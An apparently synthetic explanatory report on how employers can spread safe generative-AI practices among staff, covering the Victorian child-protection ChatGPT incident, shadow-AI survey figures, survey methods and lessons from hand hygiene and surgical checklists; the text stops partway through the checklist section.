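# Spreading Safe AI Practices Among Staff: Peers and Mandates

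## Safe AI practices at work and how they reach staff

Office workers now use generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text or code in response to typed requests, for a good deal of ordinary work, often through accounts their employers haven't approved. Safe AI practices are working habits that keep staff from leaking confidential information or sending out errors under the organisation's name when they use these tools. An employer can try to spread these habits by requiring them and enforcing the requirement with checks and penalties. It can also rely on colleagues to show each other how to use AI safely and to object when someone doesn't.

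In about September 2023, a child protection worker at the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a Children's Court report on a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The fullest account is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC). The court report recorded that the child's father had used a doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll among the parents' strengths, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided. The worker's team manager reviewed the report and signed it off. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, a department lawyer read it, found the wording strange and the risk assessment inadequate, and suspected ChatGPT. The department withdrew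 the report and filed a new one, and the errors did not affect any decision about the child. The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal details. OVIC concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that names and much other information had gone to OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT.

A suitable order could have changed a good deal, because the department had none. It had a general policy on acceptable use of technology, online courses on privacy and security, and three briefings in May 2023, for managers and leaders only, that touched on AI risks. It could block websites, but OVIC found no sign that it had blocked any AI tools. In September 2024 OVIC served the department with a compliance notice, a legal order that it is a criminal offence to ignore. The department had to forbid child protection staff to use web-based AI text tools, block fifteen named tools until 5 November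 2026, and keep looking for others to block. Such a block reaches everyone on the department's network on the same day, including people who would never take advice from a colleague.

The department could block ChatGPT but could see very little of how staff used it. Its logs showed that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of its workforce, had opened the ChatGPT website on work devices between July and December 2023, but not what they had typed. The chief information officer wrote to all of these employees asking for examples of safe and constructive use, and ten replied.

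Members of the team told the department that the worker's use of ChatGPT had been common knowledge for three or four months, perhaps longer, and that the worker had entered clients' names while showing others how to use it. A colleague could have objected at the time, before the court report was written, but only if they knew that names must not be entered. OVIC found no evidence that the department had taught ordinary staff about the privacy risks of AI tools.

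The demonstrations were also peer influence, but toward unsafe use. The department reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100. It is unclear how many of those resulted from a colleague's demonstration. No other team member admitted using the tool, reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad document came from ChatGPT or from bad practice, and the department maintains that the incident was isolated.

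Having a rule does not guarantee that staff will follow it. In March 2025 a temporary worker at the New South Wales (NSW) Reconstruction Authority, which helps flood-hit households, uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. It held personal information about 2,031 people, according to the agency's public notice, *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. *New details emerge on RA data breach* (Butcher, 2026), which covers a parliamentary hearing, reports that the worker used a personal ChatGPT account in breach of state IT policy. The agency's monitoring caught the upload, but the worker at first handed over the wrong files, and the people affected did not hear about it until October. The agency has since added mandatory training, limits on manual downloads, and controls that block uploads of personal information to AI tools.

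Similar cases are accumulating. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports a 93% rise in employees' attempts to upload sensitive data. *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* (Illingworth) recounts how staff of the Dutch city of Eindhoven put residents' personal data, including youth-care documents, into public AI sites. The council found out from a sample check of its outgoing traffic and banned the sites in October 2025. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026), a Dutch employment lawyer's advice to employers, attributes the leak to ignorance and convenience. That fits the Victorian worker, who wanted to save time and make the writing look more professional. Senior staff do this too. *CISA's interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT* (ITPro) relays a Politico report that the acting head of the US government's cybersecurity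 agency did so while the parent department blocked the tool for its other employees.

### Four practices

Using the approved tool is the simplest of the four practices in these cases. An approved (or sanctioned) tool is an AI tool and account that the employer has cleared for work use. Using anything else for work is unapproved use, also called shadow AI. The account matters as much as the software, because a provider may handle a client contract differently if an employee pastes it into a personal account rather than a business one. According to Illingworth's summary of the providers' terms, OpenAI may train its models on what people enter in a personal ChatGPT account unless they switch that off, but by default it does not train on what comes from business accounts. Google has human reviewers read some of the chats in its personal Gemini app and may keep those chats for up to three years,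 while its version for organisations rules out human review without permission.

Another safe practice is keeping restricted data out of AI tools. Restricted data is whatever the law, a contract or the employer bars from a tool, such as client files or health records. The bar can also apply to tools inside the organisation. OVIC's notice, for example, also barred child protection staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Removing names is not enough, because OVIC points out that a reader can often identify someone by combining the remaining details with other sources.

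Staff also have to check what the tool produces before anyone acts on it. The manager signed the court report, which suggests that a sign-off is weak evidence of a proper check. In its reply to OVIC, the department accepted that poorly checked output is a significant risk even when the tool is secure and approved. The risk is greater with AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves by sending messages, changing files or running code, because a check after the event may come too late. Safe practice with agents therefore includes limiting what they can do before a person has reviewed their work. For example, an agent might be allowed to draft an email but not send it, or to read a folder but not delete from it.

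Reporting failures makes it possible to correct the other practices. A failure might be a leak, a wrong answer that reached a client, or an unwanted action by an agent. A near miss is a failure that someone caught before it did harm. The passage about the doll was a near miss for the child's case, but the disclosure to OpenAI was not, and the mother, father and carer described feeling anxious and overwhelmed when they learned of it. Thomson Reuters' *When AI agents go rogue* advises law firms to settle in advance who decides that an incident has occurred and how long to keep records of what a tool did. Westhoeve warns that staff may hide their mistakes if they fear a sanction for every one.

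| Practice | Can the employer verify it? | Can colleagues see it? | How much judgement does it take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the approved tool | Mostly, on work devices; hardly at all on personal phones | Often, on a shared screen or in conversation | Little |
| Keeping restricted data out | Partly, through upload filters and the approved tool's stored prompts | Only if they happen to be watching | Some, because details can identify a person without a name |
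| Checking output and limiting agents | Agents' permissions, yes; careful reading, barely | Often, when they receive or reuse the work | A great deal |
| Reporting failures | Only the reports that arrive | They may know of the failure but not whether anyone reported it | Some, in deciding what counts |

These ratings are rough, and the rows affect each other. Illingworth notes that Microsoft stores each prompt and answer in an organisation's Copilot and that administrators can search them, so an employer can verify much more about restricted data once staff have moved to the approved tool. Knowing that their prompts can be searched could also push some staff back to using AI on their phones. An employer can require staff to sign that they have checked AI output, but they can sign without reading it. This empty compliance, which meets the measured requirement without achieving its purpose,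 is the main reason to doubt that mandates can spread all four practices. Colleagues are also limited in what they can check, since they seldom see what anyone else types.

### Mandates, peers, opinion leaders and champions

A mandate is a requirement from the employer or the law, backed by checks or penalties. One example was the ban on AI tools for Victoria's child protection staff. The guidance that the department had issued to all staff in October 2023 was not a mandate, because the department told staff never to enter personal information but also to assess the benefits and risks themselves, and it could not check what they entered.

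A peer is a colleague without authority over the person being influenced. The Victorian worker was a peer of the teammates who watched the demonstrations, but the team manager was not.

An opinion leader is someone whom colleagues already name as a person whose judgement they trust. A champion is someone who volunteers, or whom management appoints, to promote a practice and help colleagues adopt it. One person can be both. Opinion leaders usually gain their standing without a formal decision. Management can appoint a champion quickly, but the appointment does not make colleagues trust that person's judgement.

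### What farms and hospitals have to offer

Agricultural extension is the work of advising farmers on new seed, fertiliser and methods, usually through a government service or a charity. Each extension agent has too many farms to visit them all, so many services train a few farmers in each village and rely on the neighbours to learn from them. A small security team facing several thousand employees has much the same problem. Researchers can test this approach with a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups instead of individuals. They choose by lot which villages get the training, then count who has taken up the practice some seasons later. Because agents have no power to order farmers to do anything, researchers can study peer influence with hardly any mandate involved.

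For many years medical researchers published their findings in journals and expected doctors to act on them, but the findings reached practice slowly and haphazardly, according to *Is the involvement of opinion leaders in the implementation of research findings...*. Opinion-leader programmes grew out of this problem. Because health professionals work in peer groups with shared norms, the programmes try to spread practices through those groups. The programmes ask staff, by questionnaire or interview, which colleagues they find "educationally influential" (the phrase in *Professional medical education approaches*), and recruit those people to teach or endorse a recommended practice. *A cluster randomized trial to assess the impact of opinion leader endorsed evidence summaries* attributes these colleagues' influence to their being well known, respected and trusted to judge new treatments in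 local conditions.

That is close to what an employer wants from someone who can tell a sceptical team whether the approved chatbot is any good. The record is encouraging but very uneven. *Gathering opinion leader data for a tailored implementation intervention in secondary healthcare* reports a median gain in compliance of 12 percentage points across 18 studies, with individual results ranging from a 15-point fall to a 72-point rise.

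Infection-control champions are hospital staff who promote hygiene, above all handwashing, among their colleagues. Researchers who study how new practices take hold describe a champion's task as "overcoming indifference or resistance". *Mixed-methods evaluation and behavior change interventions to improve hand hygiene resources and practices* describes a 2023 scheme in Belize in which the health ministry appointed one worker from each of 12 clinics, trained them for a day and had them promote one hand-hygiene theme a week for six weeks. *The role as a champion is to not only monitor but to speak out* draws on interviews with 173 staff at ten US veterans' hospitals, all of which had hand-hygiene champions. Most interviewees described the role as peer coaching and teaching, but it could also involve monitoring the same colleagues. Like keeping client data out of an AI prompt, handwashing takes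 seconds, comes up many times a day, and is easy to skip when nobody is looking.

None of these fields closely matches an office. A farmer who copies a neighbour's better method keeps the bigger harvest, and can inspect the neighbour's field first. An employee who removes identifying details from a contract before pasting it into an AI tool only loses time. The client and the employer get the benefit, and nobody can see a leak that didn't happen. Peer influence that works among farmers may therefore do less for a practice that takes extra time, though it should carry over better where the approved tool is also the more useful one. Agricultural extension offers little evidence about mandates, since nobody there can issue one.

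Hospital staff are a closer comparison because they can be given orders, but they share a professional duty to patients that an opinion leader or a champion can appeal to. Social workers and lawyers have a similar duty, but a sales department may not. *'It depends'* (Boaz, Baeza and colleagues, 2024) drew together 86 systematic reviews of ways to get research into clinical practice. It found that most strategies had small effects, usually on what staff did, with much less evidence that patients fared better. Handwashing advice also stays the same from year to year, whereas OVIC had to order regular searches for new tools and let the department seek changes to the ban if the technology or its controls improved.

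The AI programmes themselves fill only part of the gap, because most of those studied so far promote use rather than safe use. A champion can double the number of people using the company assistant without changing what they paste into it or whether they read its output. Moving people from personal accounts to the company assistant is progress on the first practice, but if the new users had not used AI before, the employer has more people who need to learn the other three.

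## Finding out how staff use AI now

Before an employer tries to change how staff use AI, it needs to know what they already do and why, because the same unsafe habit can have different causes. One person pastes client files into a personal ChatGPT account because nobody mentioned a rule, while another knows the rule and thinks it's silly. The first person only needs to be told the rule, while a penalty might work on the second.

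*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes how a staff member at a software company interviewed colleagues by video call between July and September 2026. Of the 65 asked about the company's AI policy, 41 knew of no policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details, and six said they knew it and followed it. People who used AI on most days were only slightly better informed than the rest. The figures may slightly overstate compliance, because the form had no option for someone who knew the policy and ignored it. It's unclear whether the company had a policy, but either way it should explain its rules before enforcing them.

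### Why the published figures differ

Published survey figures vary widely, so they are a poor substitute for an employer's own findings. PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) reports that 66% had used tools they believed company policy didn't allow. Resume Now's *BYOAI Report* ("bring your own AI") reports that 76% of workers had used tools they found themselves. Lenovo's press release *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled* reports that up to a third of employees use AI beyond the IT department's oversight, despite the 70% in its title. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), an academic study partly funded by KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people, about two-thirds of them in work, and found that 48% of employees who use AI had put company information into a public AI tool.

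| Survey | Who answered | What counted | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PagerDuty | 1,250 office staff outside IT, at firms with revenue of at least $500 million, in four countries, April 2026 | Ever using an AI tool at work while believing that policy forbade it | Software for running IT operations |
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time staff at firms with 1,000 or more employees, in 12 countries, December 2025 and January 2026 | Using AI outside the IT department's oversight | Computers, and a service that manages and secures them |
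| Resume Now | 1,020 employed US adults, May 2026 | Ever using an AI tool they had found and signed up for themselves | An AI résumé builder |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees in 47 countries who use AI, November 2024 to January 2025 | Ever uploading company information to a public AI tool | KPMG sells advice; the university team ran the study independently |

PagerDuty and Resume Now asked different questions. PagerDuty asked whether people believed they were breaking a policy, so many staff at Verì's software company would have answered no, because they had never heard of the policy. Resume Now's wording also covers people whose employer has no rule against what they do, and 28% of its respondents said their employer provided no AI tools. Only some of these people are breaking a rule, but pasting client data into a free chatbot may be just as risky for the rest.

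The percentages also have different bases. PagerDuty's 66% is a share of the people who had ever used AI for work, so the share of all 1,250 respondents must be lower. A post on PagerDuty's own blog, *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026), applies the 66% to all office professionals in one place and only to AI users in another.

Resume Now's 76% is the hardest figure to believe. Even without the 16% who used their own tools "rarely", it is 60%, yet Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, based on a survey through the same online panel company five months earlier, found that only 40% had used AI for work at all. *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), from SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, found 41%. The May answers are also inconsistent, since 28% said they didn't use AI at work but only 24% said they never used their own AI tools for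 work tasks, so at least 4% must have contradicted themselves.

Lenovo's own press release doesn't support its "70% uncontrolled" figure. The closest figure in the release is that more than 70% of employees use AI every week. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* puts use outside IT oversight at between a fifth and a third. Commercial sponsorship affects which number ends up in the headline, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

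Gillespie and colleagues have the best evidence on employees hiding their AI use, although it's now about two years old. Of the employees who used AI, 57% had concealed it, for example by presenting AI-generated content as their own. Breaches of policy were most common among people who said their employer had banned generative AI, at 67%, compared with 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may not work, which may be right, but these figures cover only people who use AI. Under a ban, many cautious employees will have stopped using it, leaving the ones prepared to break the rule.

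### What logs, surveys and interviews miss

Network logs record which websites each work device connects to, so they cover people who would never answer a survey. They don't cover phones, and PagerDuty found that 50% had used a personal device for work tasks with AI. The logs also can't distinguish a personal account from a business account on the same service, which could be a large gap. Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, estimates that 67% of companies' AI activity runs through personal accounts on platforms the company has licensed, according to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026).

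Anonymous surveys can detect AI use on phones, provided people admit to it. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared admitted and actual AI use among workers on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, where a chatbot's answers can spoil the results. When they asked 504 workers directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help with a study. They also matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 other workers with those workers' Prolific records, and found that 68.4% had used AI to help with a study.

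The donors all used ChatGPT at least weekly, which explains part of the gap. But so did about 63% of the people in the survey. If those people behaved like the donors, at least 43% of the whole sample had used AI on a study, roughly four times as many as said so. Some may have forgotten, since the donors had completed more than 1,700 studies each on average and only 1% of these showed any help from ChatGPT. An employer that asks staff whether they have ever used AI could therefore get an alarming answer about something that seldom happens. It's better to ask how often they used it in the past month. Even the donated histories probably missed some use, since about three-quarters of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month.

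Interviews are the best way to learn people's reasons. Some staff told Verì's interviewer they weren't sure whether they could use sensitive information with AI, and others wanted a tool that could take it. But interviews are a poor way to count rule-breakers, because people have to admit it to another person. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) describes an earlier study that checked what university alumni said about their grades against the university's records. False denials of poor results were most common when a human interviewer asked over the phone, but they were also common online.

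Another approach is to ask people about their colleagues. *Underreporting of AI use* tried this with 338 university students. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but they put the figure for other students at almost 90%, as co-author Alex Imas explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025). Imas thinks the truth is close to 90%, but the American public broadcaster KQED points out that the students may be overestimating their peers. In an office, several people may also report the same colleague. If ten people watched the Victorian child protection worker's demonstrations, all ten could truthfully report a colleague who broke the rules. Imas also warns that staff may exaggerate their own use if their employer is keen on AI.

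### Questions that protect the person answering

Randomised response hides each person's true answer but still produces an estimate for the group. Suppose an employer asks 200 staff whether they have put client information into an unapproved AI tool in the past month. Each person tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads say yes regardless, and those who get tails answer honestly. If 140 people (70%) say yes, about 100 of them did so because they got heads. The other 40 are from the 100 or so people who got tails, so the estimate for all staff is about 40%. The general rule is to subtract 50 from the percentage who say yes and double the result.

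The doubling also magnifies chance errors. With 200 staff, the estimate of 40% has a margin of about 13 percentage points either way, compared with about 7 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Matching that precision would take three and a half times as many people, so the method is too imprecise for a single team.

The coin also protects people less than it seems to. In this example all 80 people who had broken the rule say yes, so they account for 57% of the yeses. A manager who saw one person's yes would have some reason to suspect that person, and staff may sense this. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (Vosgerau, 2018) reports nine experiments in which people worried that an innocent yes would look like a confession. Some of the resulting estimates were lower than those from direct questions, and some were below zero, which happens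 when fewer than half the group say yes. The problem disappeared when the researchers presented the behaviour as socially desirable.

Höglinger and Jann tested the method against actual cheating. They gave about 6,500 online workers a chance to win $2 on the roll of a die, let them report the result themselves, and then asked whether they had reported it honestly. Forcing some people to say yes at random, as the coin does, did no better than asking directly. In another version, people said only whether their answers to the sensitive question and a harmless one were the same. This reduced false denials but increased the number of honest people counted as cheats. An older review, mostly of face-to-face and paper surveys, found randomised response more accurate on average, though results varied widely.

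Sehgal and colleagues also tried a list experiment. Some people get a list of three harmless statements, and others get the same list with the sensitive one added. Everyone reports only how many are true of them, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who admit to the sensitive one. The estimate was 14.2%, not significantly different from the 11.3% who admitted it directly. The margin of error was wider, even though four times as many people took part.

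The case for these techniques in an ordinary office is therefore weak. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, warn that they can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. A plain question on a truly anonymous form will probably work as well. Imas thinks randomising works better when people fear punishment than when they are privately ashamed, so it may still be worth trying where staff have seen colleagues disciplined over AI.

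### Who breaks the rules

Senior leaders seem at least as likely to break the rules as anyone else. In PagerDuty's survey, 46% of them would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk hearing that they can't, compared with 39% of all respondents. Most respondents at every level, including 78% of senior leaders, thought that leaders had different rules or got different treatment. Teramind reports that 69% of top executives put speed before security when using AI, compared with 37% of frontline staff. This is weaker evidence, because a preference for speed isn't a breach, and Human Resources Director describes the study as a survey of 300 security leaders, which leaves it unclear how Teramind learned what frontline staff prefer. Senior people may also simply use AI more. Still, an employer should include them in its baseline, as the case of the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency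 shows.

PagerDuty found more use of forbidden tools at firms with 1,500 or more employees (72% of AI users) than at smaller ones (60%), possibly because large firms have more rules. But staff at the smaller firms were more likely to have put customer data into public AI tools (40% compared with 27%). An employer with few rules could therefore underestimate its risk if it counts only breaches.

A few people may also cause most of the trouble. On Prolific, 5% of the donors produced 64% of the submissions that used ChatGPT. If an office is similar, a company-wide average won't show much about where the risk is. Across the ten teams that answered the same questions on frequency, Verì found that the share of frequent AI users ranged from one in five to five in seven, though in teams that small a single answer changes the share a lot.

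### Mistakes that spoil the answers

The most common mistake is probably making staff sign in to a survey with a work account, which gives them little reason to believe it is anonymous. Breaking down the results for a team of five can also identify people. Fear of being identified may be why so few people answered the Victorian department's request for examples, which went to employees it had already picked out from its logs.

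Punishing people for what they admit does more lasting damage. Among those who told PagerDuty they had used forbidden tools, 48% said they had faced a warning, disciplinary action or some other formal consequence, so staff have good reason to be careful. If managers punish people for their survey answers, the next survey may show less unapproved use only because fewer people admit to it, and people will also be slower to report failures. The employer should promise in advance not to discipline anyone over their answers, and keep that promise even if the results are embarrassing. It should also ask what kinds of data people enter and how often, but not ask about particular leaks, since it may have a legal duty to act on those.

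The questions also need to stay the same. Verì's company changed its forms as it went along, and the team with by far the highest score, 31 frequent users out of 33, had answered on a differently worded scale, so nobody can say how much of its lead was real. An employer that rewrites its questions after introducing a new tool or a ban will have the same trouble telling whether anything changed. The first round should come before any announcement, because once staff know a ban is coming, some will give the answer they think is safe.

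## Making the approved tool the easy one to use

A baseline survey will usually find some people who know the rule and agree with it but break it anyway, because the safe way takes longer or does less. Advice from a trusted colleague or a threat from management doesn't change that, but an employer can, by supplying an approved tool that is at least as quick and capable as the one staff would otherwise use. Hospitals tried much the same thing with handwashing, which used to require a walk to the sink.

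### Alcohol rub at the bedside

In December 1994, staff at the University of Geneva Hospitals cleaned their hands on 48% of the occasions when they should have. The rate was lowest (36%) in intensive care, where staff needed to clean their hands about 20 times per patient per hour, and highest (59%) in paediatrics, where they needed to about eight times. Staff seem to have skipped hand cleaning most where it would have taken the most time, though intensive care and paediatrics differ in other ways too.

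The hospital began its programme in 1995. According to Walling (2001), in *Hand Hygiene During Routine Patient Care Is Important*, it put a disinfectant hand rub at the bedside and gave every health worker a flat, pocket-sized bottle of it. It put up posters in more than 250 places, tailored them to each ward and changed them regularly. Senior managers made the campaign a hospital-wide priority. Infection-control nurses watched staff at work, and everyone received the results in newsletters that came with their pay slips.

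Pittet and colleagues (2000), in *Effectiveness of a hospital-wide programme to improve compliance with hand hygiene*, report that compliance rose to 66% by December 1997, over seven surveys covering more than 20,000 occasions for hand cleaning. Staff used soap and water about as often as before, so they did nearly all the extra cleaning with hand rub. Use of the rub rose from 3.5 to 15.4 litres per 1,000 patient-days between 1993 and 1998. Over roughly the same period, the share of patients with an infection caught in hospital fell from 16.9% to 9.9%.

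Pittet and colleagues give the bedside rub much of the credit. They may be right, but the hospital introduced all its measures at once and had no comparison wards. Staff were also already using a little of the rub in 1993. The increase may have come from having the rub within reach, from the posters, or from knowing that nurses were watching and managers cared. *A statewide approach to systematising hand hygiene behaviour in hospitals*, an account of an Australian campaign that borrowed from Geneva, credits clinical champions, posters and feedback instead. The Geneva data fit both explanations, and telling them apart would require some wards with only the rub, some with only the posters and some with both.

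Later studies haven't settled the question. *WHO first global patient safety challenge in Hong Kong* (Lam, Ching and colleagues, 2011) reports a 2006 pilot at four Hong Kong hospitals that did have comparison wards. Compliance rose from 24% to 56% on the programme wards and from 22% to 25% on the comparison wards. This is better evidence that such programmes work, but the wards got the rub, posters and training together, so the results don't show how much the rub alone contributed.

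Ease doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Geneva's doctors had the same bottles of hand rub as the nurses, but their hand-cleaning compliance stayed at about 30%, while nurses and nursing assistants reached 70 to 80% by the end. The doctors did switch from soap to rub, so the easier method changed how they cleaned their hands but not how often. In the same way, staff might switch to a good approved chatbot and still send out its answers unread.

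*Impact of a hospital-wide hand hygiene promotion strategy on healthcare-associated infections* describes a 1,600-bed hospital in Singapore that put hand rub at the foot of every bed during the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a dangerous lung infection. Hand hygiene compliance reached nearly 90%, mainly because staff were afraid of catching the disease. It fell back to its old level once the outbreak ended, even though the hand rub apparently stayed by the beds.

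Where hand rub is placed seems to matter more than how much is available. *SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation*, US infection-control guidance updated in 2022, describes a ward where adding dispensers beyond a basic minimum brought no improvement. More than half of the hand cleaning happened in the hallway, and three-quarters of the rest at dispensers just inside the patient's door. Pocket bottles didn't help on wards that already had plenty of dispensers.

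### Shadow security

Office workers also work around rules that slow them down, and many try to be careful when they do. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company. All of them understood that the information they handled was sensitive, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it, yet many broke the security policy. The paper uses "shadow security" for the measures employees devise when they think they can't follow the official ones.

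| What got in the way | Employees who raised it | What some did instead | A likely equivalent with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secure way slowed the work | 47 | Put files on an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards | Pasting a document into a free chatbot, then deleting the chat |
| Security measures blocked the task | 53 | Had senders rename a file so that the filter let it through | Using a phone when the office network blocks the site |
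| IT support was slow | 38 | Worked under a colleague's login | Sharing one person's licence for the approved tool |
| There were too many passwords | 37 | Wrote them down | Staying in a personal account because it's already signed in |

The person with the memory stick tried to limit the risk by deleting the file, but the stick could have gone missing before then, and a deleted file may be recoverable. Removing the names from a client file before pasting it into a personal ChatGPT account also only partly reduces the risk.

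Colleagues encouraged both careful behavior and workarounds. Twenty participants said that other people's reminders or reactions made them more careful, including one whose teammate turned people's screens upside down when they left them unlocked. But the employee who described renaming files had learned the trick from someone else at work. Managers often set their own rules, although the three managers in the study said they had received no security training.

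The participants were volunteers who had answered a company newsletter, so they were probably more conscientious than average. The counts also cover only people who happened to raise a problem. Still, the study is good evidence that some rule-breakers already believe security matters. It is harder to say how many people who use unapproved AI do.

### Supplying AI tools, and why staff still go elsewhere

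Staff use AI more when their employer supplies and encourages it. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, cites Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that employer encouragement, including providing a company tool, substantially raised the number of users and how much they used it. Henseke's own study, which covers about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024, gives more weight to differences among workers. Among people whose jobs suited AI, those with a degree or a say in workplace decisions were more likely to have adopted it.

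Employees who find that AI fits their existing work also tend to use it more. Gallup's *What Separates Adopters and Holdouts* (Kemp) reports a February 2026 survey of 23,717 US employees. Among those whose employer makes AI available, 88% of the people who strongly agreed that it integrates well with their systems used it at least a few times a week, compared with 55% of the rest. The gap was about as wide for having a manager who actively supports AI (78% against 44%), and narrower for having a clear policy (68% against 47%). Some of the integration gap probably arises because people who use a tool every day get used to its quirks and learn where it fits.

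Some people won't use even an excellent tool. In Gallup's survey, 43% of non-users said they were ethically opposed to using AI. For safety purposes, the employer can leave them alone, since they aren't putting anything into a chatbot.

These studies measure how much staff use AI, not whether they give up unapproved tools once they have an approved one. Many employers have bought AI tools since 2025, but staff still use unapproved ones. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries and found that 88% of those with access to a company AI tool also used personal ones for business tasks. Hale (2026), in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. It was easier to blame a lack of approved tools in 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported on a study in which only 40% of companies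 had bought an official subscription to a language model, while staff at more than 90% of them regularly used personal AI tools for work.

Gartner's 88% is less damning than it looks because it includes people who have moved nine out of ten prompts to the company tool as well as people who ignore it completely. The figure shows that supplying a tool rarely ends outside use, but not whether it reduces that use. Finding out would require comparing the same staff before and after they got the tool, or offices that have it with offices still waiting for it.

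Employers also supply AI tools less consistently than the totals suggest. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 52% of respondents to a Resume Now survey said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. Staff seem to treat such gaps as permission to use unapproved tools. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 UK and US employees by BlackFog, a security-software company. In what appears to be the same survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if there was no approved option, according to Digitalisation World's *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace*.

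When staff have an approved tool but use another, the usual reasons are speed and capability. Gartner says that people often use personal tools to save time, and that those who use both personal and approved tools are 1.7 times as likely to report saving a lot of time, though this may be because enthusiasts use more tools and report more benefit. In Gartner's separate Australian survey (2026), staff also mentioned needing personal tools for more complex tasks, but that result comes from only about 220 people whose employers expected them to use AI. Technology Decisions' *Majority of office workers use AI at work despite policies* reports that 44% of an Australian sample had used AI to get round the limits of company-approved tools.

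Capability can't fully explain why staff use unapproved tools. Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* found that the work people took to consumer assistants included drafting and answering messages (49%), which almost any approved assistant can do. Some of these people may have had no approved tool, and Microsoft has a commercial interest because it sells one. But for simple tasks like this, habit and saving a few seconds probably matter more than the quality of the model.

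### Four choices, in order

The employer first has to choose which tool to supply. The baseline survey should show what staff use AI for. A sensible next step is to ask a dozen of the heaviest users of outside tools to try the candidate on their own tasks, without client data, and compare it with what they use now. If they find it clearly worse, a launch campaign probably won't change their minds. The comparison is worth repeating every few months, because AI companies release new models that often and an approved tool can fall behind without the IT department noticing.

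The hospital dispensers are only an analogy, but they suggest putting the tool where people already work. For most office staff that means inside their email and documents, with no separate login, and on their phones if the employer can secure the account there. One good assistant in those places would probably help more than five that staff have to look for.

The employer then has to decide which data the tool may handle. An assistant cleared only for public information is of little use to someone who spends the day on client files. Where the law and the provider's contract allow it, the employer should clear the tool for the kinds of data that most staff handle every day. The stored prompts then become a sensitive collection themselves, so the employer needs to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. Some data will stay off limits, as it did for Victoria's child protection staff.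 Those teams still have the paperwork that made ChatGPT attractive, so the employer should look for another way to reduce it, such as better templates or more administrative help.

The speed of answers to requests for new tools also matters. In the shadow security study, one employee described a new team member who waited about four months for access to the company's systems, got it when about to leave, and used other people's logins in the meantime. Signing up for a free chatbot takes a minute or two, so if approval takes months, most staff who want one will sign up before it arrives. To shorten the wait, the security team could decide within a few days whether staff may try a tool with public information only, and take longer over client data. There's no good evidence on the right deadline. It probably matters more that a named person answers every request and gives a reason, because eight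 participants in the shadow security study said they had raised concerns and nothing seemed to come of it.

Finally, some teams, such as translators or video editors, may need something that the approved general assistant does badly, and a company-wide satisfaction score won't reveal them. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend treating workarounds as the first sign that a rule doesn't fit the work, so the employer should ask these teams to show what they use and promise not to punish them for it. It can then buy the specialist tool, or allow it for limited data until a fixed date. If it does neither, it should tell the team why. It shouldn't leave the decision to the team's own manager, because that is how the company Kirlappos and colleagues studied ended up with different security rules in different teams.

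## Deciding what to make compulsory

Once staff have an approved tool that is good enough for their work, an employer can fairly order them to use it, and can add orders about data, checking and reporting. Some of those orders will work much better than others. Hospitals, for example, have made flu vaccination compulsory for staff and a safety checklist compulsory for surgical teams. The vaccination rules have usually got nearly everyone vaccinated, but in several places the checklist rules have got the boxes ticked and changed little else.

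### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its surgical checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points. Much of its purpose is to get people talking to each other. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm details such as the patient's identity and allergies. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon goes over what could go wrong. Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms the count of needles and sponges.

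Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% among the 3,733 patients who had surgery before the checklist was introduced to 0.8% among the 3,955 who had it afterwards, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The hospitals had a lot of help. Each had a local investigator in charge, and its management had to support the project. The researchers told each hospital where its care was weakest, let it fit the checklist into its own routine, and visited in person. Each hospital started with one to four operating rooms rather than all of them.

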